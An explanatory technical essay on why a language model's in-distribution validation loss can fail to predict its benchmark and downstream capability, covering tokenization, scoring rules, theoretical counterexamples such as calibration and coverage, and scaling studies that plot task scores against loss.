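# Why in-distribution validation loss can fail to predict downstream capability in large language models

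## What validation loss and task scores measure

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. They keep some text out of training and measure how badly the model predicts it. The validation loss is the average error per token (a word or part of a word) on this text, and lower is better.

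A model's downstream capability is its ability to do tasks people want done, such as answering questions correctly or writing programs that run. Developers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed format and scoring rule. They often take a falling loss as a sign of rising capability, and this often works, but loss and benchmark scores are measured on different text by different rules.

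### From text to a loss

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how loss falls as models grow, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In its collection of web pages, words averaged 1.4 tokens and tokens averaged 4.3 characters.

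At every position the model produces a probability for each entry in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Only one of those probabilities enters the loss, the one for the token that came next in the actual text. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 0.69 and 1/1000 costs 6.9. The average over all T predicted tokens is the validation loss:

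L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

The technical name for this is cross-entropy. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the computation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model starts from "I" and gives the next three words the following probabilities, invented here to keep the arithmetic simple.

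| Next token | Probability | Error in bits | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| like | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 1/256 | 8 | 5.55 |
| Average | | 5 | 3.47 |

Perplexity is e raised to the validation loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 3.47 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 32, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it faced 32 equally likely tokens.

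Validation loss also measures compression. The errors in the table add up to 15 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the least space in which the three words could be stored so that anyone with the same model could recover them exactly. Lowering the loss therefore makes the compressed file smaller. But even a perfect model could not be certain that "chocolate" comes after "I really like." Kaplan and colleagues point out that natural language has some entropy of its own, so the loss has to level off above zero.

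Because the loss is an average, very different sets of errors can produce the same value. With probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2048, the example again comes to 5 bits per token, although the model is now much worse at predicting "chocolate" and better at predicting the two words that matter less. In real text, frequent tokens account for much of the loss. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, reports that about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

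### Different tokenizers, different losses

Suppose a second model has a tokenizer that splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives them probabilities of 1/128 and 1/2. Those errors are 7 bits and 1 bit, which add up to the same 8 bits as before. The total for the sentence is still 15 bits, so the second model predicts it exactly as well as the first. But the loss is now averaged over four predictions instead of three, so it drops to 3.75 bits, or 2.60 nats, and perplexity drops from 32 to about 13.5.

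Dividing by something that belongs to the text avoids this. The usual choice is the byte, the unit in which computers store characters (one per letter in plain English):

bits per byte = total error in bits ÷ number of bytes in the text

The three words and the spaces before them take up 22 bytes, so both models score 15/22, or 0.68 bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues prefer to give all models under comparison the same vocabulary, and use bits per byte where that is impossible. Bits per byte is still slightly unfair because it leaves out any probability a model may put on other ways of splitting the same word into tokens, but the effect is typically below 0.5%.

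Validation loss also depends on how the input is laid out. If an evaluator packs several documents into one input, the earlier ones can help the model predict the later ones, so the loss may differ from what it would be if each document were evaluated separately. Losses reported by different laboratories are rarely directly comparable.

### What makes held-out text in-distribution

Kaplan and colleagues gathered their text by following links from Reddit posts that had at least 3 karma, the site's measure of users' approval. They collected 20.3 million documents, or about 22.9 billion tokens, and reserved 660 million tokens, roughly 3%, for testing. The test text came from the same collection as the training text, so loss on it is in-distribution. Some papers call this "IID loss", for "independent and identically distributed". Modern training sets mix many sources, such as web pages, code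 and text written by other models, so an in-distribution set has to contain those sources in the same proportions, known as the data mixture.

Keeping a document out of training is hard because the web is full of copies. A model trained on a near-duplicate will predict the held-out version too well. To prevent this, Magnusson and colleagues searched six training collections for paragraphs that also occurred in their test text, and deleted every document that contained one. This removed less than 1% of documents from five of the collections and 2.8% from the sixth, The Pile.

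Whether a text is in-distribution depends on the training mixture, so the same file can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. One of Magnusson and colleagues' models, trained only on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and as high as 391,171 on another that overlaps with it. The second collection contained a lot of LaTeX, the markup many scientists write in, and the web filters may have removed such text from the training data. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the model understood the science in one collection but not in the other.

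The relation between validation loss and task scores can also change while a single model is being trained. Training usually begins with pretraining, a long run of next-token prediction on a broad mixture of data. Many developers then switch to a different mixture, a stage called mid-training, and the old held-out set no longer matches the training data. These stages produce the base model. Post-training then fine-tunes the base model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for outcomes such as a correct solution. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

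Loss measured on a base model cannot reflect the substantial improvements developers make afterwards. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models' scores on a general capability index rose over time even at a fixed base-model perplexity, about half as fast as the scores of the best such models.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark needs a rule for marking a model's output right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator may count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, or may ask the model to write a letter. For mathematics, a program typically compares the final answer with a key. For code, it runs what the model wrote against tests. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

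Multiple-choice accuracy discards most of the information in the probabilities because it depends only on whether the correct option has the highest one. A model that gives 0.28 to the correct answer of a four-option question and 0.30 to a wrong one scores zero. If a little more training raises the correct answer to 0.31 and leaves the wrong one at 0.30, the model scores a full point, although the loss on the correct answer has only fallen from 1.27 to 1.17 nats. If training later raises the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05 and the score does not change.

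Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises above chance. A score also reflects both what a model knows and how well it follows the answer format. A base model may know the right answer and still lose the point because it keeps writing when the scoring rule accepts only a single letter. When validation loss and a task score disagree, the score may therefore be the misleading measure.

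### Why developers rely on the loss

Validation loss is easy to measure. One pass over a million tokens of held-out text gives a million measurements, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. Nobody has to write questions or grade answers. Magnusson and colleagues add that the text is real writing from known sources, that experts in other fields can supply it without knowing how language models work, and that researchers can refresh it by collecting more. By contrast, HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, has 164 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 0.6 percentage points.

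It is also smooth. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) and found that, with enough data, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on the tokenizer. Each doubling of the model multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Rerunning the same training from a different random start shifted the loss by only about 0.02 nats. With a curve that regular, a developer can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. Loss is available from the first hours of a run, too, when most benchmark scores are still at chance.

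In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use loss to compare models. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on held-out text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes this text as coming from the company's own codebase.

### The constant offset

To test whether low loss on one collection of web pages carries over to other text, Kaplan and colleagues took models trained only on their web collection and measured the loss on four other bodies of text: two sets of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The loss on this other text was higher than the in-distribution loss, but the two fell together and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. Their plot shows the gap growing very slowly with model size.

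"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that a model's loss on other text depended almost entirely on its in-distribution loss, measured on web pages. If a large model partway through training and a smaller one near the end of training had the same loss on the web pages, they had about the same loss on the other text. The depth of the network made no difference. This is good evidence for treating validation loss as a summary of a model, and it helps explain why the practice became common.

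Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on the same data with the same tokenizer, and they predicted only loss. They left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and warned that a smooth loss curve could conceal abrupt changes in ability, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) later loosened the constant-offset rule. It notes that a scaling law holds only for the training distribution used to fit it, and reports that losses on different data are related by a shifted power law, meaning that one loss minus a constant is proportional to a power of the other loss minus its own constant. A constant offset is the special case in which the power and the multiplier are both 1. The fitted curves extrapolated well to 20 times the computation used to fit them. One loss can therefore often be predicted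 from another, but the conversion has to be fitted again when the data change.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether loss predicts capability depends on what one wants to do with the prediction, and the evidence since 2020 differs across three common uses.

Validation loss is most reliable for ranking checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in one training run, because the tokenizer, architecture and held-out set stay the same, and usually the data mixture does too. This is also the use closest to what Kaplan and colleagues tested. The ranking can still be wrong if the mixture changes partway through the run. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the relation between in-distribution loss and capability changes abruptly at the switch.

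Ranking training recipes is harder. The models differ in their data or architecture, and when the data differ, it is not obvious whose held-out text to use. If each model is tested on its own, the losses refer to different texts, and a model trained on repetitive text can look good simply because its held-out text is easy to predict. If all the models are tested on the same text, that text will resemble some of the training mixtures more than others. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of a billion parameters that differed only in their training collection, and compared their ranking by perplexity on 16 sources with their ranking on eight benchmarks. No single source's perplexity ranking tracked the rankings on all the benchmarks. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the rank correlation was −0.77 with perplexity on one web collection and 0.94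 with perplexity on another mixture, so the two texts would lead a developer to opposite conclusions. Six models are very few, and their benchmark rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to the next (an average correlation of 0.51), so these figures suggest that the choice of text can matter but don't reliably estimate how much.

Validation loss is also used to forecast how a larger model will score before anyone trains it. The usual method fits one curve to predict loss from compute and a second to predict benchmark score from loss. The second curve is typically S-shaped, flat near chance and near the top, so an error in the forecast loss changes the predicted score most on the steep part in between. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests forecasts separately on new random seeds, training data, model families and tasks, and it gives the older curve-fitting methods the true loss to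 start from. Any errors those methods make in these tests therefore come from predicting score from loss, which can go wrong even when the loss is correct.

The question is why two models can have the same validation loss but differ in what they can do, even though that loss is regular enough to forecast across large changes in scale.

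## Theory of what a low average loss guarantees

A perfect predictor of text would have whatever competence the text displays. Real models are imperfect, and a lower average loss does not show which of their predictions have improved. Theorists have worked out how wrong it can be to infer ability from loss, and some conditions under which the inference holds.

### The part of the loss a model can reduce

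Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, introduce next-word prediction with the phrase "The food was". Suppose that in some large body of text the next word is "delicious" half the time, "expensive" a quarter of the time and "bland" a quarter of the time. Write p(w) for these true probabilities and q(w) for a model's. The model's expected loss at this point splits into two terms:

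−Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

The term −Σ p(w) ln p(w) is the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model and is 1.04 nats here. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, so no model can have a loss below 1.04 nats, and it is zero only when q equals p for every word. A model that swaps the probabilities of "delicious" and "expensive" has a loss of 1.21 nats, of which 0.17 is KL divergence.

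Entropy is the same for every model tested on the same text, so the difference in loss between two models equals the difference in their KL divergence. But nobody knows the entropy of real text, so a developer can tell which model is closer to the text's true distribution but not how close either one is.

If the KL divergence reached zero, the model's probabilities would match the text's in every context that occurs there. Given half of a proof, the model would continue it as the people who wrote such proofs would, including their mistakes. If the writers answer some kind of question correctly 10% of the time, a model that samples its answers would also be right 10% of the time. A zero divergence does not constrain the model's probabilities in contexts that never occur in the text.

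A low but nonzero average loss guarantees much less than a loss of zero. A drop of 0.01 nats per token might come from predicting proofs better or from predicting the wording of cookie notices better.

### Ten tokens out of a thousand

Suppose ten of the 1,000 tokens in a text determine whether its answers are right. Model A is slightly worse than model B on the other 990 tokens but much better on those ten.

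| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the 990 ordinary tokens (nats) | 2.010 | 1.995 |
| Probability of each deciding token | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Loss on each deciding token (nats) | 0.511 | 1.609 |
| Total loss (nats) | 1,995.0 | 1,991.1 |
| Validation loss (nats per token) | 1.995 | 1.991 |

B has the lower validation loss but is only a third as likely as A to produce each deciding token. If the ten tokens answer ten separate questions and the models sample their answers, A will get about six right and B about two. If all ten belong to one long answer, A will produce it in full about 0.6% of the time and B about once in ten million attempts.

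B loses 11 nats on the deciding tokens but more than recovers them through an advantage of 0.015 nats on each ordinary token. Any advantage above 0.0111 nats would have been enough. Differences this small are within the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds, so they can arise by chance.

The loss that matters for a task is the answer loss, which is computed only on the correct answer, given the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that this loss has the same form as the pretraining loss but differs from it, because the pretraining loss averages over every token in every document. An obvious fix is to give the important tokens more weight, and some purpose-built validation sets use weights learned from data.

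A low enough loss does rule out large failures. If a model's KL divergence from the true distribution averages ε nats per token, the ten deciding tokens in a 1,000-token text can account for at most 1,000ε nats in total, or an average of 100ε each. To guarantee that the model typically gives these tokens at least 90% of their true probability, ε must be about 0.001 or less.

### An older argument from image models

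The concern that a model can achieve high likelihood without being competent predates large language models. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) consider an image generator that uses a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. It gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives, so its total loss per image is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher. That difference is small for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the gap between two ordinary models can be thousands of nats. The generator therefore has an excellent loss even though almost everything it produces is noise. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the same kind of mixture would add less than 0.005 nats per token.

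A model can also produce good samples and have a high loss. A program that stores the training images and returns one at random produces perfect-looking pictures, but its loss on new images is very high because it assigns them almost no probability.

The mixture is a weaker argument about benchmarks than it looks, though, because benchmarks nearly always supply a prompt. Theis and colleagues explain that once the model has some input to continue, the continuation probably comes from the good component, because the input is far more probable under that component than under noise. If a prompt has ten tokens and the good component predicts each of them better by 1 nat, the odds in favor of the good component rise from 1 to 99 before the prompt to about 220 to 1 after it. Such a language model would usually produce noise without a prompt but would answer questions almost normally.

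### Confident mistakes can be cheap

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a result that does concern models with a prompt. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most large language models, and encodes the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness. Most methods in common use meet it.
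- The model always outputs the symbol it considers most probable.
- There is an infinite string whose beginning the model copies correctly at any length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is an N-bit string that the model copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on that string is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model assigns probability 1 to the string it copies well, γ is 0, and its log-perplexity on these wrongly copied strings tends to zero as N grows.

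The proof takes the string that the model copies well and flips one of its bits. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that these Transformers are continuous, meaning that changing a small enough fraction of a long input barely changes the output probabilities. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough fraction, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. This mistake counts only once in the average loss. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds 0.0007 to the average over 10,000 bits.

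Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the models' chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisier because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

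The theorem is about one model and an input chosen to make it fail, so it doesn't imply that a validation set would rank two models in the wrong order. Also, even a copy with one wrong bit in 10,000 is a failure by the theorem's standard. That is harsh for prose but normal for computer programs, which a single wrong character can break.

### When the less accurate model wins

For rankings, Veličković and colleagues use a simpler setting. A model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and always gives the answer it chooses the same probability c, its confidence. When it is wrong, the correct answer has probability 1 − c, so the loss is

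L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

All the combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same L form an equal-perplexity curve. Four models make the problem plain:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.714 |

The model with 80% accuracy beats the one with 90% because the better model is too hesitant. At a confidence of 0.8, any accuracy above 76.3% would be enough to win. Overconfidence does even more damage. The model that is right 70% of the time has a higher loss than the one that might as well toss a coin, since each of its mistakes costs 2.3 nats. To match an old loss L at a new confidence c′, a model needs an accuracy of

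a′ = [L + ln(1 − c′)] / [ln(1 − c′) − ln c′]

As c′ approaches 1, so does a′. A model that is always certain must always be right.

These reversals depend on poor calibration, meaning a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If the 90% model had a confidence of 0.9, its loss would be 0.325, much lower than the other model's. In this setting, if two models are both calibrated and better than chance, the more accurate one always has the lower loss. A developer could also fix the underconfident model by rescaling its probabilities, without changing any of its answers. The example is therefore a good reason to check calibration before trusting a small difference in loss, but weaker evidence that loss fails to capture something fundamental about ability.

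To see how often reversals happen in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to judge whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with a higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate one had one of the worst losses. The later checkpoints had become confident, which helped on familiar lengths but made their errors on longer strings add much more to the loss. This is one small model on one artificial task, but the result fits the theory, since loss tracked accuracy well in distribution and stopped doing so on the longer strings.

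### Why prediction helps classification

Despite the negative results, low loss can be useful, and Saunshi and colleagues offer an explanation for text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They argue that many such tasks amount to sentence completion. If one adds "This movie is" to the end of a review, the true probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. A model that predicts the next word well has therefore learned most of what it needs for the task.

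To make this precise, they call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities can solve it with a small classification loss τ, using no weight larger than B. They then prove that a classifier built on the model's own probabilities has a classification loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the model's excess loss over a perfect predictor, which is again the KL divergence, and γ measures how well the training text covers the task's inputs. This γ is unrelated to the one in the copying theorem. It equals 1 if the text and the inputs have the same distribution, and 0.001 if the inputs are a thousandth of the text.

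The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the KL divergence is small, the model's probabilities must be close to the true ones. The limit B on the weights then restricts how far the remaining errors can move the classifier's output. Finally, dividing by γ allows for the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the task's inputs.

If the words that distinguish the classes are rare, the classifier needs large weights to use them, so B is large and the guarantee is weak. A prompt such as "This movie is" makes those words more probable and allows a smaller B, which may be part of why prompts help.

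With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.14 when γ = 1, which is a useful guarantee. When γ = 0.001, the term is 4.5, which is worthless because a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 1 under one standard measure of classification loss. Reducing the term to 0.1 at that γ would require ε = 0.000005 nats. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly than in this worst case, and they derive a sharper bound in which the penalty nearly vanishes if the model's errors are unrelated to the context.

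They also tested whether real tasks are natural, using a small version of GPT-2. On a standard set of film-review sentences, a classifier given GPT-2's probabilities for at most 30 relevant words was right 82.6% of the time, or 85.4% with a prompt added. A classifier given 768 random combinations of all the probabilities was right only 67.5% of the time without a prompt. One given the full set of GPT-2's internal features reached 87.5%, so the probabilities of a few well-chosen words contained most of the useful information. These results support the completion idea reasonably well, but they do not extend to tasks such as writing a long program, where the model has to generate an answer and there is no short list of relevant words to check.

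The formula also gives only an upper limit. A model with a smaller ε has a better guarantee but may still do worse on the task than a model with a larger ε.

### The same probabilities, different insides

Developers often use a model's internal numbers instead of its output probabilities, and a low loss can then fail to guarantee anything about downstream performance. *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations* (Wu, Lee and Ge, 2023) studies tasks that depend on logits, the scores a model computes for each word just before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so adding 100 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Two models can therefore have the same loss on any text, yet a classifier that works with one model's logits can be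 useless with the other's.

Improbable words cause a separate problem, because lowering the logit of a word with probability 10⁻⁵ by 5 adds at most 10⁻⁴ nats to the KL divergence but can reverse the prediction of a classifier that relies on that logit. Wu and colleagues consider such a classifier unnatural, since a sentence's meaning should hardly depend on whether an absurd next word has a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰.

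They show that low loss does carry over to the downstream task under further conditions. The task must depend on only a few words and must not depend on very small logits. The model must also have an anchor vector, a direction in its internal space that can be used to estimate the combined weight of all the less likely words. That estimate determines the otherwise arbitrary shift in the logits. They report evidence that real pretrained models have such vectors, so the total failure in their example is probably not typical.

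### Coverage: whether a good answer turns up at all

Post-training depends on a different property of the base model, its chance of producing a successful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model typically produces several answers to a question and training makes the successful ones more likely, so there is nothing to reinforce if no answer ever succeeds. A simpler method, Best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, the method's success rate is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct.

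Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that success here depends on a property they call coverage. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the training data answer a prompt x with the response y, and let π̂(y | x) be the model's probability for the same response. For responses drawn from the data, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

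Cov_N is the share of responses in the data to which the model assigns a probability at least N times lower than the data distribution does, so a lower value is better. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data distribution's probability to the model's, and this average can hide the tail that Cov_N measures.

Suppose each prompt has one correct response and is always followed by it in the data. Model C gives that response a probability of e⁻², about 0.135, on every prompt. Model D gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of prompts and e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, on the other 10%.

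| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per response (nats) | 2 | 1 |
| Cov_10 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with 1 attempt | 13.5% | 90.0% |
| Success with 16 attempts | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Success with 32 attempts | 99.0% | 90.0% |

D has the lower loss and is a much better model for someone who wants one answer. But C may be a better starting point for someone who plans to train on the successful answers, because on a tenth of the prompts D will almost never succeed.

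Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient for Best-of-N. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), the success rate of Best-of-N is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the responses being covered. Good coverage is also necessary in the worst case, because for any model there is some reward on which Best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N.

A low KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be:

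Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N greater than e

But this KL divergence is for a whole response, and it generally grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats, and the bound stays above 100% until N exceeds about 60,000.

Their main theorem is more encouraging. It applies to an idealized form of training that picks, from a set of possible models, the one that gives n training examples the highest probability. Each example that a model makes N times too unlikely lowers its log-likelihood by ln N nats, so training will favor a model without many such examples. The resulting upper bound on Cov_N shrinks as n grows and doesn't explicitly depend on response length. Part of the bound also shrinks as N grows. Next-token prediction can therefore give a model good coverage while its loss is still poor. In the simplest case, a rare outcome never appears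 in the training data and the model gives it a probability of zero. The expected loss is then infinite, but coverage fails only on that outcome.

Coverage can also get worse while loss falls. Chen and colleagues trained a small Transformer to find paths through graphs. The training data chose between valid paths by one rule in 90% of the graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. As training went on, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage improved and then got worse. For example, a model that followed each rule half the time would have a loss of 0.69 nats on the choice and would find the desired path within ten attempts (pass@10) 99.9% of the time. If it shifted to following the more common rule 90% of the time, its loss would drop to 0.33 nats, but its pass@10 would drop to 96.5%.

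For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. Developers can't compute either quantity directly, because both require the true probabilities of the data. Chen and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by tournament. They compare each checkpoint with every other checkpoint and count the held-out responses to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method picked checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

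*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots. Late in pretraining, the robot never succeeded in a larger share of starting conditions, but the share in which it often succeeded also grew. If success rates in two conditions move from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the average success rate for a single attempt stays at 50%, but average pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 83%.

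It is less certain how much coverage matters for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues assume that the training data already contain good responses to the task, and that the prompts have the same distribution before and after post-training. They also say the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning are unclear. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes the more direct approach of measuring the base model's success rate and pass@k on the task before post-training. Unlike validation loss, this requires tasks with checkable answers.

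### How far the theory reaches

The flipped-bit and rare-path examples prove that low average loss does not by itself guarantee ability, and the bounds give conditions under which it does. How often real models have low loss but lack an ability depends on where their errors remain after training, which cannot be determined from these theorems. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step with loss on web pages, which gives some reason to expect errors to shrink together. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

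## Scaling studies that compare loss with task scores

In theory, a model can have a low average loss and still lack a particular ability. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers train many models and plot their task scores against their loss. If models of different sizes fall on one curve, loss is a good summary of what they can do. Several groups have found such curves since 2022, and these are the strongest evidence that loss predicts capability.

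### One curve for many sizes

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used checkpoints from models of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six had the same tokenizer and training data, so their losses are directly comparable. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt.

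When Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text from OPT's own training data, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training and a large one early in training scored about the same if they had the same perplexity. The curves separated when the researchers plotted accuracy against training compute, where smaller models usually scored higher at equal compute, or against training tokens, where larger models usually scored higher at equal token counts.

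Of the four measures tested, only perplexity accounted for the scores without model size as an additional variable. This difference is better evidence than the smoothness of any one curve, because nearly everything about a model improves during training, so nearly any measure of progress will rise along with its scores.

Their analysis of individual tokens suggests why. At a given perplexity, models of every size were improving on much the same tokens. The larger models had also stopped improving on the tokens where a 1.3-billion-parameter model had leveled off early in training, which were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation. If models learn things in roughly the same order, two models with the same average loss will make similar errors, whereas the theoretical counterexamples require two models that make different ones.

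However, the match was imperfect. Xia and colleagues generated text by favoring words to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. Larger models predicted this text worse, although they predicted ordinary text better.

They also examined six tasks on which accuracy rises suddenly, and found that it rose once perplexity fell below about 8. Until late in training, the models became better at predicting both the correct and the incorrect options, which does not help them choose. Accuracy improved when the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options diverged.

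In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models on a mixture of English and Chinese text, including three large models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters that each processed 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and found that, on each benchmark, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. For TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and for HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score.

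The correlation was weaker for harder tests, at −0.80 for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and −0.83 for its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. On these two tests, and on English and Chinese versions of the math word problems in GSM8K, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, after which scores began to climb. The flat stretch also appeared when Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain it.

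A threshold like this limits what a developer can forecast. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. A developer who had only those models would have concluded that loss was unrelated to math or exam scores, and could not have predicted that the scores would rise.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern in figures Meta published for its LLaMA models. The one exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published curves caused this, but they could not check.

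Both studies held the training data fixed. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) gives an early reason to doubt that the result holds when the data varies. It reports that perplexity tracked scores well within one model's training but was a poor guide across models trained on different collections of text.

### Models from different laboratories

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares 31 public models from different organizations. It measures their loss on external text in bits per character, which allows comparison across tokenizers. Across 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics, average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell.

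This result extends the evidence that loss tracks task scores to models trained with different recipes. But it used loss on a chosen outside text, so it is only weak evidence about the loss each developer measures on its own held-out data. The 31 models also varied widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The relation may not be linear everywhere. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tests code models on a new collection of GitHub code. It first gives each base model a small amount of extra training in the format of the tests, to make the comparison fairer, and finds a logarithmic relation. A logarithmic curve ranks models in the same order as a straight line, so the difference matters little for choosing between existing models. It matters more for forecasts, because the two curves diverge beyond the range of the data.

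### A formula for average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used the relation between loss and task scores to make forecasts. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of mostly web text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They varied the number of training tokens per parameter from 5 to 640. A ratio of about 20 gives close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but developers often train small models for much longer because these are cheaper to run.

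Their formula relates L, the loss on held-out text from C4, to the average share of questions a model gets wrong:

Err(L) = a − b × exp(−cL)

The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to trained models. Because of the exponential term, the same reduction in loss lowers the error more when the loss is already low. With a = 0.85, b = 3 and c = 1, values invented here for illustration, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 reduces the error from 70% to 60%, and lowering it again to 2.0 reduces the error to 44%.

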